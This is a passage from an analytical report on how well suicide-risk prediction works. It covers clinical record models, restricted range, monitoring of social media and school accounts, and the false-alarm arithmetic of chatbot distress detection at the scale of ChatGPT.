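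Those adults could prove their age, but they would give up some privacy. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) limits that loss by requiring companies to offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. Companies must generally delete the age data straight after the check. The 10,000 minors whom the software took for adults are a more serious problem, because they would get only the protection that every adult gets.

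A company can avoid this problem in California by giving everyone the child protections. But a general-purpose chatbot that limited adults to two hours a day would be of little use for work, so most large companies will probably check ages instead. Adults would then get few of the new protections, although many are vulnerable. In the Mental Health UK poll, 64% of people aged 25 to 34 had used a chatbot for mental health, the highest share of any age group.

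It would be better to apply the least restrictive protections to adults too. An adult loses very little if a chatbot can't encourage self-harm, discourage them from seeking help or urge them to keep conversations secret. Adults lose much more from time limits and memory restrictions, so there is a better reason to confine those to children.

### When a universal rule gets in the way of detection

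Some universal restrictions would also make it harder to notice that a particular user is in trouble. From January, New York will bar chatbots from using a minor's health or personal information if it comes from an earlier session or is more than twelve hours old. It will also bar them from asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. The rules cover most conversational AI, not just companion apps, and apply to anyone the company has not shown to be an adult.

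Both rules aim to stop chatbots from building intimacy with children, and they may well do so. But it is unclear how much concern a chatbot may still express. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law doesn't make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she can't sleep, and on Wednesday that she has stopped seeing her friends. The two facts are more worrying together than apart. Under New York's law, the chatbot could not use the first when it replied to the second. California's restriction on memory, which starts in July, exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so the chatbot could use both there.

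## Whether prediction gets weaker among people already at high risk

Protecting everyone avoids the need to rank people, but a clinic with fifty places or a chatbot company with a small team of reviewers still has to choose among people it already knows are in danger.

Among people already at high risk, flags are more often right because more of the group will come to harm. But these people have a lot in common, so the facts that distinguish them from the general public may not help much to tell them apart. Most comparisons between hospital settings have found that predictions discriminate less well among psychiatric patients than among patients in general. The size of the drop varies widely, and one very large study found none between two groups of patients with different levels of risk.

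### How a good flag can become useless

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 5,000 are psychiatric patients. Within a year, 50 of the patients attempt suicide, and so do 50 of the other 95,000 people. The only information available for predicting an attempt is whether someone is a patient.

1. Across the whole population, the flag picks out 50 of the 100 people who attempt suicide, a sensitivity of 50%.
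2. It also picks out 4,950 of the 99,900 people who do not, or about 5%. The likelihood ratio is 50 / 5, or about 10.
3. Among the 5,000 patients, it picks out everyone. Sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 0%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the flag separates no one.

For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here it is 0.73 in the whole population and 0.5 among the patients.

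The earlier comparison of one flag in three populations used a likelihood ratio of 10 for all three. With that ratio, we would expect about 9% of flagged patients here to attempt suicide, but the true figure is 1%.

Real models use hundreds of facts, but many of them work like this flag. A psychiatric diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a past admission helps distinguish psychiatric patients from the public, but nearly everyone on a psychiatric ward has at least one of them. Statisticians call this problem restricted range.

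A chatbot company would face this problem after detecting distress. Peart and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Explicit suicidal language distinguishes them from other users, but a reviewer can't use it to decide which of the 1,500 to look at first, because they have all used such language.

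### Accuracy in outpatient, inpatient and emergency care

The clearest evidence of a drop comes from Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts. For *An Efficient Landmark Model for Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, researchers built a separate model for each of three groups of patients and tested it on one randomly chosen visit per patient. These results use a year of records and a threshold that gives 95% specificity:

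| Group | Patients who attempted suicide within six months | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General outpatients | 0.02% | 0.92 | 65% | 0.3% |
| Psychiatric emergency patients | 1.62% | 0.74 | 29% | 8.7% |
| Psychiatric inpatients | 1.51% | 0.78 | 33% | 9.3% |

A flag was about 30 times as likely to be right in the emergency group as among general outpatients. But the base rate in the emergency group was about 80 times as high, and the likelihood ratio fell from 13 to 6. If the likelihood ratio had stayed at 13, about 18% of the emergency flags would have been right.

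The emergency model also missed far more people. Out of every 10,000 emergency patients, 162 attempted suicide, and the model failed to flag 115 of them. Among general outpatients, fewer than one in 10,000 attempted suicide without being flagged.

Each model was trained on patients from its own setting, so the drop cannot come from using a model on unfamiliar patients. A lack of examples does not explain it well either. The emergency group was about a hundredth of the size of the outpatient group, but roughly 210 of its patients attempted suicide, compared with roughly 240 in the outpatient group.

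*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a study by Kate Bentley and colleagues at the same hospital network. The study covered 812,114 assessments of 89,957 patients. Clinicians rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high, and the researchers built models from the 87 items the clinicians recorded during the assessment.

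| Setting | Attempts within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Both did worse as the base rate rose, and the decline was larger for clinicians. Their ratings were moderately useful in outpatient care but only slightly better than chance in emergency departments, where a wrong decision may matter most. The two studies share several researchers and a hospital network, so they are not fully independent.

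Walsh and colleagues ran one model across a medical centre in Tennessee. For suicide attempts within 30 days, its AUC was 0.84 in the general adult hospital, 0.70 in the emergency department and only 0.54 in psychiatric care. Their first explanation is restricted range, since mental health risk factors are common among psychiatric patients. They also note that the psychiatric group was small. Only 85 people in the entire study attempted suicide, so the uncertainty around the 0.54 is much wider than the published confidence interval of 0.539 to 0.548.

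Their remaining explanation is that psychiatric care can prevent an attempt that a model correctly forecast, which makes the forecast look wrong. Suppose 100 patients would attempt suicide without extra care, and a model flags 60 of them because their histories look worst. Staff notice the same histories, give those 60 patients extra care, and prevent half of their attempts. That leaves 70 attempts, 30 of them by flagged patients. The model's measured sensitivity is 43%, although it flagged 60% of the patients who would have attempted suicide without extra care. Some of the apparent drop in psychiatric settings may therefore result from good care.

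### Where discrimination holds up

In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) predicted suicide attempts about equally well after mental health visits to specialists and to general medical clinics. They used 25.8 million visits in seven American health systems. A suicide attempt followed within 90 days of 0.65% of the specialist visits and 0.33% of the general ones. The best model had an AUC of 0.858 for specialist visits and 0.847 for general visits, so discrimination was slightly better in the group at higher risk.

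The two groups were fairly similar, since all the visits concerned mental health and depression was common in both (73% of specialist visits and 57% of general ones). Their base rates also differed only twofold, compared with 80-fold between general outpatients and psychiatric emergency patients in Massachusetts. Moving from one partly selected group to another may weaken prediction only slightly, because most of the restriction in the range of risk has already happened.

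Models can also predict well within a narrow group. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* reports a C index of about 0.84 among patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who had received opioids. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* reports an AUC of 0.83 for non-fatal events after emergency mental health visits, although AUCs in earlier studies of similar patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

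The individual studies that Spittal and colleagues list are just as mixed. In an Iranian study of 3,790 people who had already attempted suicide, a flag multiplied the odds of suicide by only 1.8, raising the estimated chance from 8.4% to 14%. In a Swedish study of psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39, a flag multiplied the odds of self-harm or suicide by 14. In the general population of South Korea, a flag multiplied the odds of suicide by only 3.1.

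Some of that variation comes from where each team set its threshold. The average of sensitivity and specificity depends less on the threshold. That average was 72% for both the Swedish and South Korean models and 62% for the Iranian one. By this measure, a model for psychiatric patients did as well as one for the general public, but the model for people with a past attempt did worse.

AUCs from different studies are hard to compare, however. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* applied the same method to the same group of veterans and reported a C index of 0.74 for a combined outcome that included less serious events, but 0.67 for suicide alone. Changing the outcome can therefore produce a gap more than half as large as the one between outpatient and emergency care in Bentley's study. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they suggest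 that discrimination falls most between patients in general and psychiatric patients.

### Patients rated low-risk who died

Restricted range is harder to overcome if patients hide their suicidal intent, the one fact that would distinguish them from each other. Patients who have been hospitalized before may have a particular reason to hide it, since they know that disclosing it can get them readmitted.

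The National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH) collects data on suicides by people under mental health care in the UK. According to NCISH's *The assessment of clinical risk in mental health services* (2018), in one year 1,538 people died by suicide within 12 months of contact with services. Clinicians had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their final contact. NCISH (2026) counted 1,691 suicides by people under recent mental health care in 2023.

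It would be easy to read the 88% as the share of patients who hid their intentions, but it records what clinicians concluded, not what patients told them. Three things could have gone wrong:

- **The clinician underestimated known risks.** Many of the patients had a history of self-harm, substance misuse or money problems. In separate work, NCISH found the overall quality of risk assessment and management unsatisfactory in 36% of cases.
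- **The patient concealed suicidal thoughts.** The clinician may then have made a reasonable judgement from false information.
- **The risk rose afterwards.** The last contact could have been months before the death. Even a week can be too long, since NCISH finds that the days of highest risk after leaving hospital are now the fourth and sixth.

The 88% also doesn't show that clinicians' ratings contain no information. That depends on how they rate patients who survive. If clinicians rate 12% of all patients above "low", the rating is worthless, because 12% of the patients who died had that rating too. If they rate only 2% of all patients above "low", those patients are six times as common among the deaths as among patients in general. In either case, a service that gave extra help only to patients with a higher rating would miss 88% of the patients who died. This matters because, for 80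 of the 85 main risk tools that British services used in 2018, the score or outcome determined how staff managed the patient.

Patients' own statements provide direct evidence of concealment. Galynker, Cohen and colleagues (2025) state in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome* that up to 75% of people who die by suicide explicitly denied suicidal intent at their last meeting with a health professional, a figure at the upper end of earlier findings. Some of those denials may have been true at the time, because suicidal thoughts can change quickly.

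Galynker and colleagues want psychiatry's diagnostic manual to include a new diagnosis that does not rely on patients admitting to suicidal thoughts. Its central symptom is a frantic feeling of being trapped in an unbearable situation. A patient must also have emotional disturbance, loss of control over their thoughts, agitation or another sign of overarousal such as insomnia, and sudden withdrawal from other people.

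Many of these symptoms are easier to observe than a private intention, but they may be too common to forecast deaths. In a survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, 14.1% of American participants scored above the cut-off. About 49,500 Americans died by suicide in 2022. Even if all of them had scored above the cut-off beforehand, only about one in a thousand people with such scores would have died by suicide within the year. The diagnosis may still be a good reason to offer treatment, because people in that state are suffering whether or not they are about to attempt suicide.

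Records can be used to identify some of the people who do not disclose suicidal thoughts. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (2025) compared screening questions with an algorithm among children in emergency care. The algorithm uniquely identified 127% more of the children who later attempted suicide than the screening did. Sometimes answers are missing for reasons other than concealment. In the data that Shortreed and colleagues used, the questionnaire item on suicidal thoughts had a recorded answer at only 16% of specialist visits and 9% of general ones.

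What people disclose also depends on who they think is asking. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which a virtual human interviewed people for clinical screening. Participants who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was operating it. People may therefore tell a chatbot things they would not tell a clinician. They could become less open if they expect an honest answer to alert a parent or a reviewer.

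### Unequal accuracy across groups

A model can be accurate on average and still fail a particular group of patients. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reported that Yates Coley and colleagues had found a racial gap in two models that predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit.

One of the models in the *JAMA Psychiatry* paper had an AUC of 0.83 for White patients and 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. When it flagged the top 10% of visits, it identified 62% of the suicides among White patients and 10% of those among Black patients. The figure for Black patients is based on few deaths, but even the upper end of its confidence interval (0% to 23%) is far below 62%.

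Too few recorded deaths may be part of the cause. In the later data from Shortreed and colleagues, suicide followed 0.027% of specialist visits by White patients and 0.002% of those by Black patients. A model trained on deaths therefore has very few deaths among Black patients to learn from. The rates for attempts were much closer, at 0.71% and 0.52%, so a model trained on attempts should be less affected.

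A model trained only on suicide attempts may rank men too low if the aim is to prevent deaths. In the same data, women were more likely than men to attempt suicide after a specialist visit (0.71% compared with 0.55%), but men were more than twice as likely to die by suicide (0.036% compared with 0.015%).

Later studies have begun to check for such gaps. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested existing models on 13,761 patients, 94% of them American Indian or Alaska Native. Walsh and colleagues' earlier test of one of those models reported no patients from these groups. The study of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder found comparable rates of missed cases and false alarms for Black and White patients, so accuracy does not always differ between groups.

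Checking one measure is not enough, because a model can do better for a group on one measure and worse on another. In the highest-risk group that Walsh and colleagues identified, Black patients had one suicide attempt for every 176 predictions and White patients had one for every 373, so a flag was about twice as likely to be right for a Black patient. This can happen when a model underestimates a group's risk and flags only the most obvious cases, which would also make it miss more of the people who need help. The numbers are small, since only 18 Black patients in the study attempted suicide.

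### Why a pattern across people may not fit one person

Everything so far concerns differences between people. A clinician or chatbot talking to someone needs to know whether that person is currently in more danger than usual, and may not be able to tell from a pattern across people.

Suppose that spending a day alone worsens suicidal thoughts by two points for the half of a group who are lonely, and eases them by two points for the half who live with someone abusive. The average effect is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that time alone does not matter, even though it affects everyone in the group.

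A process is ergodic if variation between people matches variation within one person over time, so that findings about a group apply to its members. Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus tested whether this holds in 2018, using six sets of repeated measurements. Averages for groups and individuals agreed to some extent, but the spread around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Group statistics can therefore look much more precise than they are for any one member.

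*Heterogeneity in suicide risk* (Coppersmith, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same problem in suicidal thoughts. It tested a prominent theory that feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from others lead to hopelessness, which leads to a desire for suicide. For up to three months, 111 adults and 145 adolescents who had come to hospital with suicidal thoughts or behaviour rated these feelings several times a day. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person and counted a link between feelings as shared if at least 75% of the sample had it.

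None of the links the theory predicts passed that test in either sample, including the one between hopelessness and suicidal thoughts. The test was strict, since a link that held for 70% of people would have failed. The researchers also had to leave out about half of the adults and 43% of the adolescents, mostly because they had answered too few surveys, and the method sometimes gets the direction of a link wrong. The results are good evidence that hopelessness is not an equally useful warning sign for all suicidal people, though they don't show that the theory is wrong for everyone.

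In the phone-location study by Auerbach and colleagues, the warning sign was a change from the adolescent's own habits, so flagging everyone who spent a lot of time at home would have misused the finding.

### How much error could better data remove?

Even a model that estimated every patient's risk exactly would raise false alarms. Suppose that, of the 5,000 patients in the first example, 1,000 each have a 4% chance of attempting suicide within the year and 4,000 each have a 0.25% chance. The expected number of attempts is 50, with 40 in the higher-risk group and 10 in the other. If the model flagged everyone in the higher-risk group, its sensitivity would be 80%, its specificity 81% and its AUC 0.80, but 96% of the patients it flagged would not attempt suicide that year.

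In that example, more data could not improve the model, because the remaining variation in outcomes is due to chance. A real model with an AUC of 0.80 might be at such a limit or well short of it. Researchers cannot tell which from the AUC alone, but they can add new information and see whether accuracy improves.

More detail from health records has added very little. Shortreed and colleagues compared a simple model that used about 100 facts with complex models that used 1,500, including the timing of each diagnosis and prescription. For specialist visits, the AUC rose from 0.848 to 0.858. In Massachusetts, six months of records worked about as well as a patient's entire history, and adding medication, procedures and text from clinical notes made no substantial difference. After emergency visits, knowing whether someone had used any mental health service in the past 180 days was about as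 useful as a month-by-month count.

Patients' own answers have helped more. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2022) followed 1,818 patients who had come to an emergency department with psychiatric problems. Clinicians' predictions had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 within six months. A model based on patients' answers to a short questionnaire reached 0.76 and 0.77, so asking patients is clearly useful even if some conceal their risk.

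In Bentley's study, a model that used only what clinicians had written down raised the AUC in emergency departments from 0.60 to 0.76. Some of the uncertainty that had looked like chance therefore came from not making good use of the available facts, though Large and colleagues may be right that much of the uncertainty about suicide is due to chance.

Other errors are much harder to remove. A relationship may end next week for reasons nobody knows today, and no measurement of the person's current state would reveal it in advance. Learning someone's individual warning signs could help, but a model needs many examples. A person can rate their suicidal thoughts hundreds of times in three months, whereas most people in these studies make no attempt during that time. A personal model can therefore learn what usually comes before someone's suicidal thoughts, but to predict an attempt it has to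 rely on data from other people.

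## What social media and school monitoring show about detecting self-harm risk

Health records rarely show how someone feels right now, but people sometimes reveal it in a post, a message or a search. Some of these people have never seen a clinician, so they have no records to score. *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* cites research linking suicidal statements online to suicide attempts and deaths, so what people write carries some information about their risk.

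But software that reads such text can detect only the signs of risk that someone has written down, and it has to find them in an enormous amount of ordinary writing.

### How Facebook's system worked in 2018

Facebook used to rely on users to report worrying posts by their friends. Many posts went unreported, or the reports came too late, so in 2017 the company began to search for them with machine learning. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes the design, and Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, explains how the engineers got it to work. A list of keywords had not been enough, because people complaining about their homework use some of the same words as people who are suicidal. The system that replaced it had five steps:

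1. One classifier scored the text of a post and another scored the comments under it. Each had learned which phrases were more common in posts that expressed suicidal thoughts than in posts that did not.
2. A further program combined these scores with other facts, such as the time of day, the day of the week and the number of reactions. Text accounted for about 80% of the result in the best version.
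3. If the combined score passed a threshold, the post went to trained reviewers. Software also set the order in which they read reported posts, according to Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), so that urgent cases would not wait behind trivial ones.
4. A reviewer decided whether the person might be at risk. If so, Facebook showed them helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend the next time they opened the site.
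5. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook could contact local authorities. By September 2018 it had worked with first responders on more than 1,000 welfare checks that began with the software.

The fourth step was badly timed for a short crisis, because someone who posted and then put the phone away might not see the helpline number until the worst had passed or they had already harmed themselves.

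At first the software raised too many false alarms to be useful to the reviewers. Card attributes the breakthrough to a better set of training examples, posts that friends had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. These posts resembled real crises much more closely than random posts did, so the software had to learn finer distinctions.

Comments were especially useful because people in imminent danger tended to get replies asking where they were, while less urgent posts drew general offers of support. Facebook called friends' reports and comments its strongest signal, which means the system worked best for people whose friends were already worried. An isolated person would get fewer such comments, and a private conversation with a chatbot has none.

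Neither account gives the system's sensitivity or the share of its flags that were correct. In 2021, Facebook added a warning to both that the details might be out of date.

### Meta's newer alerts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, still contacts emergency services about posts that suggest a credible risk of suicide. It made over 19,000 such referrals in 2025, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with the 1,000 welfare checks from 2018, which included only cases the software had found.

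The main change in 2026 was to involve parents. Instagram now alerts a parent if a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). The alerts began in four English-speaking countries and have been available worldwide since August. Meta chose the threshold after analysing how people search and consulting its suicide-prevention advisers. It accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary, but worries that parents will stop paying attention if they get too many.

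In July, Meta added similar alerts for conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. A dedicated AI system flags conversations, and a person reviews every flag before Meta alerts the parent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta sends the alert. It is also building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age whose conversations suggest an imminent risk of suicide.

Both kinds of parental alert reach only families that have set up Instagram's supervision tools. Teenagers whose parents are absent or uninterested are less likely to be covered. Meta also notified the teenagers in these families before the search alerts started, so some may now be more careful about what they type.

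OpenAI has a gentler response for some cases. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had begun passing conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that follows safety guidelines more consistently. A mistaken flag does the user almost no harm, so the threshold for flagging can be low.

### What the software learns to recognise

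A classifier learns from examples that someone has already sorted into labeled groups. Facebook's labels came from its reviewers' decisions, so the software learned to reproduce those decisions. It had no information about which of the people under review went on to harm themselves.

Most academic research has the same problem. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 studies, 38 of them about suicide or self-harm. In 104 of the 136, the labels came from signs on the platform, such as the forum someone posted in, a hashtag, or a statement about their own health. Seven used questionnaires, and only six used clinical or service records.

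Labels that people assign by hand can also be a poor guide to danger. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), a computer science lecturer and four undergraduates labelled 2,499 Reddit posts using criteria that psychologists had validated. The top category, "attempt", was for posts mentioning a past attempt. A post about recovering from an attempt ten years ago would therefore go in the top category, while a post by someone in danger tonight would go in the lowest if it contained nothing explicit about suicide.

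Even *Reading Between the Signs* (2025), which tries to predict adolescents' future suicidal thoughts, trained its detector on annotators' readings of forum posts. Two people labelled the first 100 posts and compared their answers, and one of them labelled the rest alone. Most of the non-suicidal examples were random posts containing none of a short list of suspicious words, which made them unusually easy to tell apart from the suicidal ones. Suicidal posts made up 28% of the final set, far more than a moderator would see on an ordinary forum.

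Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested how much the choice of label matters. They studied schizophrenia rather than suicide, because they had posts from 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 55 healthy people. They trained three models on Twitter users who merely seemed to have schizophrenia, and a fourth on some of the real patients. They then tested all four on patients and healthy people whom none of the models had seen:

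| Who was in the "schizophrenia" group | People in that group | AUC on the same kind of people | AUC on diagnosed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a schizophrenia charity | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who said they had schizophrenia | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| People whose statements psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosed patients | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that scored best on its own data did worst on real patients. Its AUC of 0.20 was much worse than chance, meaning it usually ranked healthy people above patients. It identified two of the 20 patients and wrongly flagged five of the nine healthy people. Followers of a charity probably include carers, clinicians and campaigners, so the model had learned to recognise people who talk about mental health. It also treated swearing as a sign of being well. One of the other models missed a patient who posted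 mostly about travel and hobbies.

The final test included only 29 people, so the exact figures are very uncertain. The first three models were also trained on Twitter posts, whereas 99% of the patients' and healthy people's posts came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues checked that the language on the two sites was similar, but the change of site may still explain part of the fall from 0.95 to 0.20, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

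Newer research on suicide shows a smaller gap in the same direction. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. When the labels came from people judging users' posts, the reported AUCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.995. When they came from users' own answers to a questionnaire or to questions about suicidal thoughts, most AUCs fell between 0.6 and 0.8. One model, SAIPH, was tested against both kinds of label and had an AUC of 0.88 against annotators' labels and 0.80 against survey answers.

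García-Martínez and colleagues judged 13 of the 18 studies to be at high risk of bias and none to be at low risk, so even the lower figures may be too high. An AUC of about 0.75 is close to what health-record models achieve for suicide, but the social media models mostly had the easier task of detecting thoughts people had at the time, while the health-record models were forecasting deaths. What people write online is more current than their medical records, but using it has not yet produced much better discrimination.

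### Monitoring pupils' school accounts

Many American schools monitor students with a system much like Facebook's. Gaggle, one of the main providers, scans what students write and search for on school accounts and devices. Its staff review what the software flags and alert the school if they think the problem could be serious. The Associated Press and The Seattle Times reported in March 2025 that Gaggle covered roughly 6 million students in about 1,500 school districts.

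In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, the Associated Press found later in 2025. Gaggle's staff had screened the alerts, but school officials decided that almost two-thirds of the incidents were not a problem, including more than 200 set off by homework. The figures include alerts about violence and sexual content, so the share of false alarms could be higher or lower for self-harm alone.

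A false alarm at a school can have much more serious consequences than an unwanted helpline number. The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 cases in which a child was taken for an involuntary psychiatric examination, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but the count doesn't show how many.

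Monitoring software can flag old writing as if it showed current risk. The New York Times reported in 2024 that police had gone to the home of a 17-year-old girl in Missouri at night because monitoring software had flagged a poem she had written years before. The software may have correctly identified what the poem expressed, but the poem was no evidence of how she felt that night.

Pupils can also lose their privacy even when no one misjudges their risk. In Vancouver, Washington, the district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents that Gaggle had flagged, some about depression, suicidal thoughts and abuse.

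Missed cases are harder to study, because a district's alert records include only the pupils the software flagged. In 2023 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reviewed the evidence and interviewed school staff and others who work with these systems. Some interviewees described at-risk pupils whom nobody would otherwise have identified. But RAND found little evidence of either benefits or harms, and no comprehensive research on whether monitoring helps prevent suicide.

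### The arithmetic of a very large platform

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) is the source of the earlier estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group.

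ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* (2025) put the first group at roughly 1.2 million people. Suppose that a detector had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, both of which are assumed values:

1. Of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs, it would flag 1.08 million and miss 120,000.
2. Of the other 798.8 million, it would wrongly flag 1%, or about 8 million.
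3. That makes about 9.1 million flags a week, of which 12% would be right.

ChatGPT has grown since then. More users would mean more flags of both kinds, but the 12% would change only if the detector or the share of users in crisis changed.

Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and assumes that a person reviews every flag, takes five minutes over each and works 40 hours a week:

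| Specificity | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.08 million | 39.9 million | 3% | 85,000 |
| 99% | 1.08 million | 8.0 million | 12% | 19,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.08 million | 0.8 million | 57% | 3,900 |
| 99.99% | 1.08 million | 0.08 million | 93% | 2,400 |

The true specificity of OpenAI's software may be well above 99%. If the company simply counted the users its software flagged, the software flagged 0.15% of all users, and its specificity would be at least 99.85% even if every flag were wrong. But OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how it made the estimate, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. Some of the 1.2 million users in the estimate could be false alarms.

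Software often checks each message rather than each user's whole week, so it needs a higher specificity. If each check had a specificity of 99% and the errors were independent, someone who sends 50 messages a week would have about a 39% chance of at least one false flag that week. To wrongly flag only 1% of such users, the software would need a specificity of about 99.98% per message.

Human review can remove many false alarms, but it also dismisses some real cases. Suppose reviewers at the 99% level correctly judge 90% of the real cases and 90% of the false alarms. They would pass on about 970,000 real cases and 800,000 false ones, so 55% of the remaining flags would be correct. But they would also dismiss 108,000 people who had explicitly written about planning or intending suicide, in addition to the 120,000 the software had missed. The true result would probably be worse, since reviewers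 would read the same text that the software misclassified.

OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also reports that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

All these figures concern explicit signs. Saltz and Leibowicz note that implicit signs, such as describing oneself as a burden, are harder to detect, and signs spread over a long conversation may be harder still. The 12% also measures detection, and a flagged person's chance of attempting suicide would be much lower.

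### What people type before a crisis

Public posts and chatbot conversations are a small part of what people write. Some researchers have instead collected nearly everything that volunteers type or see on their phones to find out whether language changes before a crisis.

In *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing*, Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues (2025) captured about 7.5 million screenshots over 28 days from 79 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They counted words from a list of 276 that a crisis line had used to identify urgent chats. Words about suicidal thoughts and general distress appeared more often when people reported being suicidal, both in comparisons between people and in comparisons of the same person at different times.

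On the crisis line, the list found 98% of the urgent chats, and 66% of the chats it flagged were urgent. But most people who contact a crisis line are in distress, while a phone screen also shows news stories, song lyrics and other people's messages. That may be why counting crisis-related words worked only modestly well in the screenshot study by Jacobucci and colleagues.

Recording only what someone types excludes other people's words, but the base rate of suicide-related entries is still low. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* includes a group of 30 children and teenagers aged 8 to 16, and researchers read all 54,221 of their entries. Only 34 were related to suicide. The best word list had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 0.40 out of a possible 1. If a list with that score had found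 all 34 entries, it would also have flagged about 100 unrelated ones.

*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at the days before a crisis. It covers five adolescents who were hospitalized for suicidal crises during a six-month phone study and had typed an average of about 21,000 entries each. The study compared each teenager's language with their own average.

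In four of the five, suicide-related language and negative messages became more common in the ten days before hospital admission. Negative messages tended to peak five to ten days before admission, and suicide-related language rose most in the last five days. One teenager used suicide-related language 11 times as often as usual on the day before admission.

Like location data, typing data was still available when the teenagers didn't answer surveys, and people in crisis may be the least likely to answer them. The phones recorded typing on 96% of the days leading up to admission, while the teenagers answered surveys on only 33%.

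But the same signals also appeared at times when no crisis followed. Treves and colleagues chose these five teenagers from 223 participants because the teenagers had been hospitalized, so the study can't show how often similar rises occurred among the others. The fifth teenager had no rise in either signal before a suicide attempt, despite typing more than 200 entries a day that month. Other phone studies also have mixed results. Kim and colleagues report that rising anger and falling positive emotion in messages distinguished suicide attempts from lower-risk periods, but that words about oneself or about sleep did not do so reliably.

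Two clinicians also read what the five teenagers had typed in the last ten days. They found conflicts with other people and trouble at school that the software had missed, mostly because it could not use the surrounding conversation to interpret each entry.

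## Whether chatbots recognise distress that emerges over a conversation

The software that missed the teenagers' troubles at school processed each typed entry without access to the conversation around it. A chatbot, by contrast, normally processes everything the user has written in a conversation before each reply, so a remark about lost sleep is still available an hour later, when the user mentions skipping meals. In 2026, several teams tested whether chatbots connect such remarks.

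### When each message falls below the threshold

A safeguard that judges one message at a time can miss a pattern even if it judges every message correctly. Suppose that 0.15% of a chatbot's users are in serious distress, and that a classifier acts once a user's chance of being in serious distress passes 10%. Over an evening, one user mentions poor sleep, lost appetite, trouble concentrating, cancelled plans and a lack of motivation. Each remark triples the odds of serious distress.

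1. A single remark raises the chance from 0.15% to about 0.45%. The classifier starts afresh with each message, so its estimate never gets any higher.
2. Together, the five remarks multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which gives a chance of about 27%.
3. A classifier that carried its estimate forward would pass 10% at the fourth remark.

The real figure would be lower than 27%, because people who sleep badly often eat badly too, so the second remark adds less evidence than the first. A running total also creates false alarms, because almost anyone will mention a bad night, a missed meal and a cancelled plan over a few months. The program would have to give older remarks less weight and take account of signs that the user is well.

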